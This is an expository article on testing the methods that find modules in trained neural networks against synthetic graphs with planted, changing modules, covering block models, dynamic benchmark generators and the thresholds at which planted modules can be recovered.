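# Testing methods that find modules in neural networks on synthetic graphs with planted, changing modules

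## Graph modules, neural network modules and the planted test

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Researchers represent friendships, food webs and the chemistry of cells as graphs. Many of these graphs contain modules, which are groups of nodes more strongly connected to each other than to the rest of the graph. Network scientists, who study such graphs, also call modules communities and have many methods for finding them. Some researchers have since applied these methods to trained neural networks, hoping that the modules they find will have separate functions.

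Methods that find modules in neural networks are hard to test because nobody knows beforehand which modules a trained network contains. Network scientists had the same problem with social and biological data, so they turned to synthetic graphs. They choose the modules first, use a program to generate a random graph containing them, and check whether the method finds them. Newer programs also make the modules grow, merge, split and vanish over time, so these graphs seem like a natural stand-in for a neural network whose parts form during training. But the important question for interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, is whether a good result on such graphs is a reason to trust the method on a trained network.

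### Graphs, partitions and block models

An edge can carry a weight, a number that gives the strength of the connection. A graph of $n$ nodes can then be written as a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, or zero if they share no edge. A partition assigns every node to exactly one group. Many module-finding methods return a partition.

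The stochastic block model (SBM) is the standard way to generate random graphs with modules. Paul Holland and colleagues introduced it in 1983 to study social networks. It takes a number of nodes $n$, a division of those nodes into $k$ groups, and a $k$-by-$k$ matrix $P$ of probabilities. For each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$, in groups $g_i$ and $g_j$, it draws an edge with probability $P_{g_i g_j}$, independently of every other pair. The planted partition model is the special case in which every pair inside a group has probability $p_{\text{in}}$ and every pair in different groups has probability $p_{\text{out}}$.

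Take eight nodes, put 1 to 4 in one group and 5 to 8 in the other, and set $p_{\text{in}} = 0.8$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.1$:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Eight nodes make 28 pairs, of which 12 lie inside the groups and 16 run between them. A draw therefore has on average 9.6 edges inside the groups and 1.6 between them. The researcher then shuffles the node numbers and hides the groups. A method given only the edges and the fact that the groups are equal in size must pick the planted partition out of 35 possible ones. This is usually easy at these settings. In about 6% of draws, though, at least one node has no edge to its own group, so its edges either give no information about where it belongs or suggest the wrong group. The planted partition is still the right answer in those draws, because the researcher fixed it before generating any edges.

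If the two probabilities are equal, the edges carry no information about the groups. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is larger, nodes connect mostly outside their own group. Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues call this pattern disassortative in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* (2011). *Exact Recovery in the Stochastic Block Model* (Abbe, Bandeira and Hall, 2014) shows a graph of 600 nodes in two groups, first with the nodes scrambled and then with them sorted by group. A module-finding method has to recover the groups from the scrambled graph.

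According to the survey *Community Detection and Stochastic Block Models* (2017), theoretical computer scientists typically use the name "planted partition model" for what statisticians call the "stochastic block model" and mathematicians call "inhomogeneous random graphs". The narrower sense of "planted partition", with just two probabilities, is more useful because it refers to the case where the contrast between those probabilities determines how clearly the modules stand out.

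### Drawing a neural network as a graph

A simple neural network is a stack of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on a value called its activation. Training adjusts the weights. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made each unit a node and tried two ways of setting the strength of the edges. One uses the absolute value of the weight between two units, and the other uses the squared correlation between their activations over a set of inputs. Both discard the sign, so an edge doesn't show whether one unit excites or suppresses the other.

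The weight graph of a layered network is unusual in network science because weights run only between neighbouring layers. Two units in the same layer never share an edge, even if they have similar functions. A planted partition model therefore describes such a graph poorly, since it uses one $p_{\text{in}}$ for every pair in a group. *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks* (2018), an early attempt to fit a probabilistic community model to trained networks, groups units one layer at a time, putting together those whose strong connections to the neighbouring layers follow the same pattern. A general SBM can also express this structure, with separate blocks for each layer and zero probability of an edge within a layer.

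Interpretability researchers speak of circuits more often than of modules. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation whose parts jointly contribute to some behaviour. Its nodes are components or internal representations, and its directed edges are flows of information. In one of the paper's examples, a small language model has read the sequence A B C A B and should predict C. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies information about each item to the position after it. A second head uses that copy to find what followed the earlier B.

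Researchers find a circuit like this by starting from a behaviour and looking for the parts that produce it. A module search starts from the graph alone, so the two methods may not find the same units. Two circuits can also share components, but modules in a partition can't overlap.

### Structural and functional modules

"Module" therefore has two meanings in a neural network. A structural module is a group of units defined by the connections among them. A functional module is a group of units that together perform an identifiable sub-task.

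Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, build one graph from weights and another from correlations between activations, then measure how well the two graphs' partitions agree. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and steered an agent around a small grid. A training penalty on long connections pushed the networks towards separate parts. Even with both graphs, the researchers changed weights inside the modules to find out what each module did. Units can be active together without contributing to the same function, so a correlation graph is only weak evidence of function.

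Network science has often treated structural modules as functional ones. *Community Structure in Graphs* (2007) describes communities as groups of nodes that "probably share common properties and/or play similar roles", and Decelle and colleagues note that groups in a graph are often called functional modules. There is good reason to make this connection in metabolic networks, where communities can correspond to known cycles and pathways, but in neural networks it is a hypothesis.

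A group of neurons that work together may not form a module in the graph of the network's weights. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) linked two neurons in the open model Llama-3.1-8B if both mattered for the same predictions unusually often across ten million prompts. They then ran a module-finding algorithm on the resulting graph. One of the groups consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model follow the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing all six disrupts most of these predictions, but removing any single one does almost no damage because the neurons contribute in parallel and can partly replace one another. Neurons that work in parallel don't need strong weights between them, so a search on the weight graph could easily miss this group.

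### The logic of the planted test

The test is a chain of four steps:

1. Choose a partition of the nodes. Its groups are the planted modules.
2. Generate a graph from that partition, with a block model or one of its relatives.
3. Run the method on the graph, with the partition hidden.
4. Compare the method's answer with the planted partition.

Girvan and Newman used the planted test in *Community structure in social and biological networks* (2002). Each of their graphs had 128 nodes in four groups of 32, with 16 edges at every node. They moved more and more edges from within groups to between groups, and plotted the share of nodes that their algorithm still placed correctly. In *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks* (2004), they drew the edges independently, as in the planted partition model, and averaged over 100 graphs per point. One algorithm was almost always right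 until nearly eight of a node's 16 edges went to other groups. Groups can still be found near an even split because a node has only 31 possible partners in its own group and 96 elsewhere, so its edges are still about three times as dense within its group as outside it.

Tests of this kind remain routine. *Evidence thresholds of collapsed structured block models* (2026) runs eight planted designs with ten random seeds each, including graphs with weighted edges, signed edges and several layers of edges. It measures recovery with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for chance agreement. Because the planted modules are strong and the fitted model matches the generator, the paper rightly treats near-perfect recovery as expected and reports it only as a check that the code works.

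Trusting a method on a trained neural network requires two further assumptions that the chain does not test. The first is that the synthetic graph resembles the real one in whatever affects the method. This is difficult to achieve even for the networks that network scientists usually study. *RECCS* (2025), which presents a generator of more realistic test graphs, reports that SBMs often produce disconnected planted modules, even when the settings come from real networks whose clusters were all connected. The second assumption is that the structural modules of a trained network are also functional ones. A block-model graph provides no evidence about this because its nodes compute nothing.

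### Why interpretability has no answer key of its own

Engineers choose the architecture and training data of an ordinary neural network, but training sets the weights, so there is no designed set of modules to compare the result with. Careful study of the trained network may not establish what its modules are either. In a survey, Barez and colleagues describe research on networks trained on group operations, such as composing permutations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of the learned algorithm in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader one. The survey lists as an open question whether such explanations have an objective ground truth at all.

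One substitute for a known correct answer is earlier human analysis. *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to search for circuits, measures "ground-truth recovery", the fraction of the components in published human analyses that the discovered circuit contains. But the analysts may have missed components, so if a method returns one they did not list, this measure cannot show whether it is an error or a discovery. Methods can also miss components that the analysts did list. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on a much-studied task, in which a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence, different methods and metrics pick out different parts of the known circuit, and no single configuration recovers all of it.

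Another substitute is faithfulness, which measures how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the whole model's behaviour. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and shows that the more faithful circuit can perform worse on held-out examples.

Experiments that remove or isolate groups of neurons give stronger evidence, but only about the groups that a method has already found. Shilov and colleagues removed each candidate group to see whether the model's prediction changed, then kept the group and removed its neighbours to see whether the prediction stayed the same. By these tests, groups of at most 128 neurons explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For the remaining prompts, the model may have no such group, or the method may have missed it. The researchers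 list a failure of the partitioning step as a possible cause.

They could partly check their results against 28 neurons that earlier work had tied to arithmetic. Their scoring rule put 17 of these among its top 40 for addition. This checks the scores that go into the graph, but not the search for modules in the graph. A planted graph can be used to check that search, because the researcher knows every module in it and can count the ones that the method missed.

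### Two separate literatures

Evolving block models come from statistics and network science. *A functional tensor model for dynamic multilayer networks with common invariant subspaces* (2025), for instance, describes a model that can represent modules splitting and merging. Finding modules in trained neural networks is a topic in interpretability research. Searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study that tests an interpretability method on an evolving block model.

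The closest work, *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (Moradi, 2025), plants modules in the input data. Moradi generated tables in which known groups of input columns jointly determine the outcome, and trained ordinary predictive models on them. He then linked columns that tended to influence the same predictions and looked for modules among them. His method reached an ARI of 0.78 against the planted groups, compared with 0.52 for clustering the raw columns by correlation. However, the nodes of his graph are inputs, so the result gives little evidence about units inside a network, and the planted groups do not change over time.

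*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) clusters the hidden neurons of each layer and links two clusters in adjacent layers when more than half of the possible connections between them are active. It then compares the resulting graph with the known intermediate steps of the function that the network learned. These steps provide a computational ground truth, whereas a block model would provide only a pattern of edges.

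Any argument for testing interpretability methods on evolving planted graphs therefore has to combine results from two fields that developed separately. No one has yet directly measured the most important link between these results, which is whether a method's score on planted graphs predicts how well it does on trained networks.

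## Generators whose modules grow, merge, split and vanish

The planted partition model gives every node in a group the same expected number of edges, and researchers usually make its groups equal in size. Few real networks look like this. Later generators made single graphs more realistic, and others let the modules change from one snapshot (the graph at one time step) to the next. Unlike a generator of static graphs, one with changing modules needs a rule for what happens to the old edges.

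### More realistic static graphs

A node's degree is its number of edges. In a plain SBM, nodes in the same group differ in degree only by chance. A degree-corrected SBM also takes a target degree for each node. Vu-Le, Anne and colleagues (2025), in *EC-SBM Synthetic Network Generator*, describe the version in the software package graph-tool. This version takes each node's group and degree, along with a table of edge counts within each group and between each pair of groups. It then places edges at random so that the graph comes close to the given degrees and edge counts.

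The LFR benchmark, which Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi published in 2008, varies the sizes of the modules as well as the degrees. *Community Detection through Likelihood Optimization* (2018) calls it the most widely used synthetic benchmark for comparing module-finding algorithms, and describes its construction:

1. Draw a degree for each node from a power law, so that most nodes have few edges and a few have very many.
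2. Draw module sizes from a second power law, so that they add up to the number of nodes.
3. Assign nodes to modules, making sure that each module is large enough to hold the internal edges of its members.
4. Connect the nodes at random, then rewire edges until each node has a share $\mu$ of its edges outside its own module.

The mixing parameter $\mu$ controls the difficulty. According to *Community detection algorithms* (2009), all modules are well defined as long as $\mu < (N - n_{\max})/N$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest module. In a graph of 1,000 nodes whose largest module has 100, the limit is 0.9. Modules can therefore be well defined even when nodes have most of their edges outside their own module, because random connections would put even more edges there.

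EC-SBM, the generator that Vu-Le and colleagues propose, keeps every planted module connected. When they fitted graph-tool's SBM to 74 real networks, the median share of planted modules that came out disconnected was between about 30% and 70%, depending on the method used to cluster the real networks. EC-SBM prevents this by first placing enough edges in each module to hold it together. If disconnecting a real cluster requires removing at least $k$ edges, the generator starts the matching module with $k+1$ nodes that are all joined to each other, then attaches each further node to $k$ earlier ones. For $k = 2$, it starts with a triangle and attaches each new node by two edges, so the module stays connected if any one edge is removed.

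The generator then uses an SBM to add the remaining edges, and deletes duplicates and edges from a node to itself. The second stage adds the nodes that belong to no cluster, and the third adds edges to nodes still below their target degree. The resulting graph always has the same number and sizes of modules as the original, but *Using Stochastic Block Models for Community Detection* (2025) notes that it only approximates other properties, such as the diameter and the degrees.

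EC-SBM can copy a real network only after some method has divided it into clusters, and different divisions produce different synthetic graphs. This seriously limits its use for neural networks, because a researcher would first have to run a module-finding method on the trained network, and the planted modules would then reflect that method's definition of a module.

### Modules that follow a wave

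The simplest way to make modules change is to follow a fixed schedule. *Benchmark model to assess community structure in evolving networks* (Granell, Darst and colleagues, 2015) uses a triangular wave $x(t)$, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 over the first half of each period of $\tau$ steps and falls back to 0 over the second half.

Their grow-shrink benchmark has two modules, A and B, with $2n$ nodes between them. At time $t$, module A has

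$$n_A = n - nf\,[2x(t + \tau/4) - 1]$$

nodes and B has the rest. The fraction $f$ sets how much of a module leaves at the extremes, and the shift of $\tau/4$ makes the modules equal at the start. The paper uses $n = 32$, $f = 0.5$ and $\tau = 100$. Module A therefore shrinks from 32 nodes to 16 by step 25, returns to 32 by step 50, grows to 48 by step 75 and is back at 32 by step 100.

When a node moves, the generator deletes all its edges and draws new ones, with probability $p_{\text{in}}$ for each node in the new module and $p_{\text{out}}$ for each node in the old one. Nodes that don't move keep their edges to each other. Each snapshot is still a draw from the planted partition model with the current modules.

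The merge-split benchmark starts with two modules of $n$ nodes and never touches the edges inside them. The generator first draws the number of edges between the modules when they are separate, $m_{\text{um}}$, using $p_{\text{out}}$, and the number when they have merged, $m_{\text{m}}$, using $p_{\text{in}}$. It puts all $n^2$ pairs of nodes from different modules into a random order, and at time $t$ it connects the first

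$$m^*(t) = [1 - x(t)]\,m_{\text{um}} + x(t)\,m_{\text{m}}$$

pairs in that order. With 32 nodes in each module, $p_{\text{in}} = 0.5$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.05$, the number of edges between the modules climbs from about 51 to about 512 over 50 steps, or roughly nine new edges per step. The generator then removes them in reverse order. The planted answer changes from two modules to one before the densities are equal, at the point where the modules become statistically indistinguishable.

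This merge also raises the number of edges in the whole graph from about 547 to about 1,008, so a program could detect the merge by counting edges, without finding any modules. A mixed version puts four modules in one graph, where one pair exchanges nodes while the other pair merges and splits.

The nodes in these benchmarks never change. Beckus and Atia (2020), in *Sketch-based community detection in evolving networks*, added a birth-death benchmark in which nodes appear and disappear. It uses the same wave, and the size of its first module is

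$$n_A = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x(t+\tau/4) \ge 1 - \gamma/2 \\ n\,[1 - x(t+\tau/4)] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The parameter $\gamma$ sets the minimum module size, $\gamma n/2$ nodes. With $n = 200$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and a period of 100 steps, the module starts with 100 nodes and loses four per step. The generator deletes these nodes from the graph instead of moving them elsewhere. At step 20 only 20 nodes remain, and the module vanishes. At step 30 the generator creates 20 new nodes and rebuilds the module from them. It grows to 200 nodes by step 75 and then starts to shrink again.

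A second module goes through the same cycle half a period later, so one grows while the other shrinks. At these settings, the two together always have between 180 and 200 nodes. The benchmark therefore tests how a method handles nodes coming and going much more than how it handles changes in the graph's size.

### Nodes that change module at random

Researchers who want to prove what any method could recover need simpler dynamics. Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, use a block model in which each node changes its label independently. From one snapshot to the next, a node keeps its label with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it draws a new label from the distribution $q$ that set the labels at the start, and the new label may happen to be the old one:

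$$P(g_i(t) = r \mid g_i(t-1)) = \eta\,\delta_{r,\,g_i(t-1)} + (1-\eta)\,q_r.$$

Here $g_i(t)$ is the group of node $i$ at time $t$, and $\delta$ is 1 if its two labels are equal and 0 otherwise. This is a Markov process, so a node's next label depends only on its present one. With $k$ equally likely groups, the chance that a node is in its original group $s$ steps later is $\eta^s + (1-\eta^s)/k$. For four groups and $\eta = 0.9$, this chance is 92.5% after one step and about 51% after ten.

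The number of groups and the edge probabilities are constant, so modules never merge, split, appear or vanish. They only exchange members, and their sizes fluctuate around the same average.

The generator also draws all the edges again for every snapshot. This keeps the mathematics tractable, because edges at different times are related only through the labels, but it also means that few edges last from one snapshot to the next. One of the paper's simulations has 512 nodes in two groups and an average degree of 16. Even if no node changed group, only about 3% to 6% of the edges in one snapshot would still be there in the next. Friendships don't change this abruptly, and neither do the weights of a neural network, which training adjusts in small steps.

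One remedy is to let edges persist. *Dynamic degree-corrected blockmodels for social networks* (2017) includes a model in which an edge between two nodes makes an edge between them more likely at the next step, but the modules are fixed. *Disentangling group and link persistence in Dynamic Stochastic Block models* (Barucca, Lillo and colleagues, 2017) combines persistent edges with nodes that change modules. For each pair of nodes, its generator copies the previous state, edge or no edge, with probability $\xi$, and otherwise redraws the pair using the current modules.

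The graph now changes gradually, but much of it reflects earlier groupings. With $\eta = 0.9$ and $\xi = 0.8$, the state of a pair is four steps old on average. Once the process has run for a while, the gap between the edge probabilities inside and between the current groups is only 57% of the gap that the researcher set. The formulas in the paper also imply that the snapshot fits the groups from two steps earlier better than the current ones. Such a lag appears whenever $\eta^2\xi/(1-\xi)$ is greater than 1. A method that correctly found the strongest structure in such a snapshot would be marked down because the planted groups have since changed.

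### Changing few edges or keeping them random

Cazabet, Boudebza and Rossetti (2020), in *Evaluating Community Detection Algorithms for Progressively Evolving Graphs*, describe a conflict between two requirements. A gradually changing graph should get from one partition to the next with as few edge changes as possible, but a block model requires the edges inside a module to be random, without traces of earlier partitions. A generator cannot fully satisfy both once the density of a module changes.

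Their example starts with two separate modules of four nodes. Each is a clique, meaning that every possible edge is present, so there are 12 edges in total. The two modules then merge into one module of eight nodes with density 0.5, where density is the share of possible edges that exist. Eight nodes have 28 pairs, so the merged module needs 14 edges. Adding two edges between the cliques achieves this with the fewest changes, but the result is still two cliques joined by two edges, while the planted answer is one module. A generator that instead chose 14 of the 28 pairs at random would include both original cliques only about once in 334,000 attempts.

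Redrawing the module solves this problem but changes more edges. On average, it removes six of the 12 old edges and adds eight between the former cliques, making 14 changes instead of two.

Granell and colleagues avoid the conflict in their merge by giving the merged module the same density as the two original ones. The internal edges can then stay as they are, but the total number of edges has to grow. Cazabet and colleagues wanted larger modules to be less dense, because they had found this pattern in a collection of large real networks. In their generator, a module of $n_c$ nodes has density

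$$p_{\text{in}}(c) = (n_c - 1)^{\alpha - 1},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$ makes every module a clique. With $\alpha = 0.8$, a module of five nodes has a density of 0.76 and a module of 100 nodes has a density of 0.40. A second parameter, $\beta$, sets the density between modules as a fraction of what the formula gives for the whole graph.

The generator gives each pair of nodes a fixed random number between 0 and 1, called the pair's latent affinity. If a module needs $q$ edges, the generator connects the $q$ pairs in it with the highest affinities. Because the affinities are independent of the modules, the edges inside a new module are as random as a block model requires. Many edges still survive a change of modules because the same pairs tend to rank highest.

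The number of edge changes this avoids depends on the densities. When two modules of 20 nodes merge into one of 40, with $\alpha = 0.8$, the density falls from 0.56 to 0.48. With latent affinities, about 87% of the edges inside the two old modules survive the merge, but a fresh draw would keep only 48%. For the two four-node cliques, the method avoids no changes, because every pair in a clique has an edge whatever its affinity. The generator still makes 14 changes on average, but it spreads them out by changing one edge per step.

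Other generators relabel the nodes first and change the edges afterwards. In *RDYN*, Rossetti (2017) gives every edge a random lifetime. When it runs out, the generator renews the edge with probability $\nu$ if it lies inside a module and $1-\nu$ if it runs between modules. To merge or split modules, RDyn changes only the labels. If $\nu$ is above one half, edges that the new labels place between modules tend to disappear sooner, and new edges form mostly inside the new modules. Until this has happened, the labels describe the graph poorly, so RDyn outputs a planted partition only when its conductance, which is based on the share of a module's edges that leave it, is low enough. Rossetti points out that this check gives an advantage to methods that also look for low conductance.

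*Generating temporal networks with the Ascona model* (Koovely, 2025) presents a generator that works in continuous time. New edges start at random moments, on average $\lambda$ per unit of time, and each lasts for a random time with mean $1/\mu$ (here $\mu$ is a rate, not the mixing parameter of LFR). The number of edges settles around $\lambda/\mu$. To merge two modules, the generator changes the probabilities it uses to pick the ends of new edges and leaves existing edges to expire. A fraction $e^{-\mu s}$ of the old edges therefore remains at time $s$ after the change, or about 5% at $s = 3/\mu$. In one of the paper's examples, four modules become two at time 100, and a window from 90 to 110 shows a mixture of both structures. Here too the graph lags behind its planted modules, but only after a change, and the researcher knows when the change happens, so the transition is easy to leave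 out of the scoring.

### Writing the history first

When a generator changes modules at random, it can be hard to test a method on a particular kind of event. *Random walk based snapshot clustering for detecting community dynamics in temporal networks* (2024) notes that this randomness can make versions of LFR adapted to changing networks evolve unpredictably. Several generators therefore let the researcher first specify how the modules change, then produce edges to match.

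Cazabet and colleagues created a small language for describing these changes. Each instruction specifies an event and its parameters, a delay, and the modules that must exist before the event can begin. One of their scripts starts with modules of 5, 8, 20 and 8 nodes. The first two merge after 30 steps, and the module of 20 splits into modules of 15 and 5 after 75 steps. Another module appears, vanishes and comes back several times with the same members. While an event is under way, the affected nodes have no planted module, so there is no correct answer against which to check a method's output for those nodes.

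The language also requires the researcher to decide when a module counts as the same module over time. The script includes a case modelled on the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are all replaced one by one. Other nodes replace the members of one module until no original member is left, and then the original nodes form a module again. Either module could reasonably keep the original name. A partition of a single snapshot doesn't determine which one should, so the script has to assign the names.

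In *Mosaic benchmark networks*, Asgari, Cazabet and Borgnat (2023) define a module as a set of nodes together with a time interval. The modules cover all nodes and times without overlapping, and some can be empty, with no contacts between their nodes. For each module, the generator draws a fixed backbone of node pairs that can interact, then places brief contacts between those pairs at random times. It can also rewire some contacts to add noise. A completely different grouping can abruptly replace the current one, as when schoolchildren leave their classes to have lunch with friends.

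Brisson, Bothorel and Duminy (2025), in *DynBenchmark*, argue that earlier generators are too rigid, because most have a constant number of nodes and some make modules change in regular cycles. Their own generator works in three stages. It first creates empty modules, each with a time of birth, a lifespan and a size at every step, and settles how many members flow from each module to the next step. Then it assigns nodes to the modules so that they follow these flows. Finally it draws a graph for each snapshot with an SBM. The researcher supplies most of the settings as probability distributions. The paper's experiments used these values:

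| Parameter | Setting |
|---|---|
| Snapshots | 10 |
| Modules over the whole run | 10 |
| Size at birth | normal distribution, mean 50, standard deviation 20, minimum 10 |
| Lifespan in snapshots | normal distribution, mean 5, standard deviation 2, cut off at 3 and 7 |
| Change in size per step | none, or normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 |
| Share of members who stay (core nodes ratio) | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |
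| $p_{\text{in}}$ | 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 |
| $p_{\text{out}}$ | 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 or 0.1 |

These choices give 96 combinations, and Brisson and colleagues generated 100 histories for each. The core nodes ratio has the strongest effect on the histories. When it is 1 and module sizes are constant, each module keeps the same members for as long as it exists. When it is 0.25, three quarters of a module's members are new at each step, and its members come from 4.3 earlier modules on average, counting itself. It is debatable whether such a module is still the same one, and the edges can't be used to decide because the SBM draws each snapshot's edges without regard to those in the previous snapshot.

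The newest of these generators controls the speed of change directly. Zhong, Mondragón and Clegg (2026), in *A model for generating temporal networks with dynamic community structure guided by mutual information*, ask the researcher for a first partition, and then for a target similarity between each snapshot's partition and the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. A genetic algorithm searches for a partition that meets the target. It keeps a pool of candidate partitions and alters them by adding or removing nodes and by splitting or merging modules. It then ranks each candidate by

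$$1 - \left(|\text{similarity} - \text{target}| + \lambda\,\frac{|n - \hat{n}|}{\hat{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes in the candidate, $\hat{n}$ is the number the researcher asked for, and $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong number of nodes counts. Once it has the partitions, the generator draws time-stamped edges for each step with a $p_{\text{in}}$ and a $p_{\text{out}}$.

This is convenient for testing how fast modules can change before a method can no longer track them. But one large split and many small moves could give the same similarity, so a researcher studying a particular event would do better to script it.

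Many tests of new methods still use cruder designs. *Revisiting Dynamic Graph Clustering via Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses an older family of synthetic graphs with 30,000 and 100,000 nodes, each built around one type of event. One version splits or merges 20% of the modules and another hides 10% at each step. These graphs are far larger than the scripted ones. The generator of Cazabet and colleagues must store an affinity for every pair of nodes, which currently rules out very large graphs.

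### Choosing a generator for a neural network

Ordinary training changes a neural network's weights but does not add or remove units. If the nodes are units and the edges are weights, a suitable generator should therefore keep the nodes fixed and carry most edges over from one snapshot to the next. Generators that redraw every edge are a poor match, even though the theory is clearest for the simplest of them. They also make a method that pools snapshots look better than it should. Each redrawn snapshot provides independent evidence about the modules, whereas neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) contain nearly the same weights.

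Nodes that appear and vanish matter more if the nodes are features (patterns of activity that represent something in the input), since a network can acquire features during training. In either case, the researcher would have to adapt the generator, because none of these benchmarks, as published, arranges its nodes in layers. The table compares the generators whose modules change.

| Generator | Events | Do edges persist between snapshots? | Can nodes appear or vanish? |
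|---|---|---|---|
| Granell and colleagues | Growth, shrinkage, merge, split | Yes, except the edges of nodes that move | No |
| Markov labels, Ghasemian and colleagues | Single nodes change module | No | No |
| Markov labels with edge memory, Barucca and colleagues | Single nodes change module | Yes, with probability $\xi$ per pair | No |
| Birth-death, Beckus and Atia | Birth, death, growth, shrinkage; merge and split in the mixed version | Yes in the parts taken from Granell and colleagues | Yes |
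| RDyn, Rossetti | Merge, split | Yes, until they expire | Not in the original; optional in the Python library CDlib |
| Mosaic, Asgari and colleagues | Any sequence of groupings, including sudden changes | The backbone lasts as long as the module; contacts are momentary | No, but nodes can fall silent |
| Event language, Cazabet and colleagues | All of the basic events, plus return and gradual replacement | Yes, through latent affinities | Yes |
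| Ascona, Koovely | All of the basic events, plus return | Yes, for random lifetimes | No |
| DynBenchmark, Brisson and colleagues | All of the basic events | No | Yes |
| Similarity-guided search, Zhong and colleagues | Growth, shrinkage, merge, split | No | Yes |

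## When planted modules can and cannot be recovered

A generator can plant modules so weakly that the finished graph contains almost no evidence of them. Missing these modules is not a flaw in the method, so a researcher who sees a low score needs to know whether any method could have done better. Physicists and mathematicians have answered this quite precisely for the simplest block models.

### The threshold for a single graph

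In a planted partition model with $n$ nodes in $k$ equal groups, a node has on average $c_{\text{in}}/k$ edges inside its own group and $c_{\text{out}}/k$ edges to each other group, where $c_{\text{in}} = np_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}} = np_{\text{out}}$. The mean degree is therefore $c = [c_{\text{in}} + (k-1)c_{\text{out}}]/k$. The theory covers sparse graphs, in which $c$ stays fixed as $n$ grows large. Many real networks are similarly sparse. *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2012) gives the example of a LinkedIn network with about seven million nodes and only 30 million edges.

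No method can place every node of a sparse graph correctly, because a share $e^{-c}$ of the nodes has no edges at all, as Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, points out. At a mean degree of 3 this is about 5% of the nodes. The theory therefore sets a lower bar, which is to place more nodes correctly than guessing would, by a margin that doesn't vanish as the graph grows. The threshold for this is

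$$|c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}| = k\sqrt{c}.$$

To see where it comes from, start at one node and follow the edges outwards. Short loops are rare in a large sparse graph, so the surroundings of the node look like a tree. Each edge acts as an unreliable copier of labels. With probability

$$\lambda = \frac{c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}}{kc}$$

the neighbour has the same label, and otherwise its label is a random draw from all $k$. After $r$ edges the correlation with the first node has shrunk to $\lambda^r$, but there are now about $c^r$ nodes at that distance. Their labels together give a signal proportional to $c^r\lambda^r$, while the random noise grows only as $\sqrt{c^r}$. The ratio of signal to noise is $(c\lambda^2)^{r/2}$, which grows with distance if $c\lambda^2 > 1$ and fades if $c\lambda^2 < 1$. The condition $c\lambda^2 = 1$ is the threshold above in another form. Kesten and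 Stigum found it in the 1960s while studying branching processes, and it now carries their names. *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks* predicted in 2011 that it also governs block models.

With two groups and a mean degree of 16, the gap between $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ has to exceed 8 for the groups to be recoverable. At the threshold, $c_{\text{in}}$ is 20 and $c_{\text{out}}$ is 12, so a node has on average ten edges inside its group and six outside. That difference is obvious to someone who already knows the groups, but no method can find them from the edges alone. With four groups, the threshold is at seven edges inside and nine outside. Girvan and Newman's test graphs also have four groups and 16 edges per node, so the limit for any method on them should be near nine outside edges per node, although 128 nodes are too few for the formula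 to be exact.

### What is proved, and for how many groups

The threshold has been proved for two groups. Mossel and colleagues showed that at or below it, knowing the whole graph and one node's label doesn't help to guess the label of another node picked at random. Strictly below it, no test can reliably tell the graph from a plain random graph with the same mean degree, so a method that reports no modules there gives a good answer. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) then gave an efficient algorithm that works everywhere above the threshold, and Massoulié independently proved the same result.

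Part of the 2012 proof relies on counting cycles, which are closed loops of edges. A plain random graph has on average $c^\ell/2\ell$ cycles of length $\ell$, and planting two groups adds another $(c\lambda)^\ell/2\ell$. For long cycles, this surplus exceeds the random variation in the count only if $c\lambda^2 > 1$, the same threshold as for the tree.

With more groups, efficient algorithms still work above the threshold. Mossel, Sly and Sohn (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees*, proved that recovery below the threshold is impossible for three or four groups if the mean degree is large enough. At small mean degrees, recovery below the threshold is sometimes possible for four groups whose nodes connect mostly outside their own group.

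For five or more groups, theory predicts a range below the threshold in which an exhaustive search through all labelings would succeed but no known efficient method does. Mossel and colleagues proved the corresponding result for labels passed along a tree, and earlier work had confirmed it for some block models. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) cites growing evidence that the problem is hard in this range. Ghandali simulated this range with five groups, using belief propagation, an algorithm in which nodes repeatedly update their guesses from those of their neighbours. The algorithm stayed close to the true labels when it started from them, but every algorithm that started without information stayed at chance. A planted test can therefore greatly overstate a method's performance if the planted labels leak into the method's starting point.

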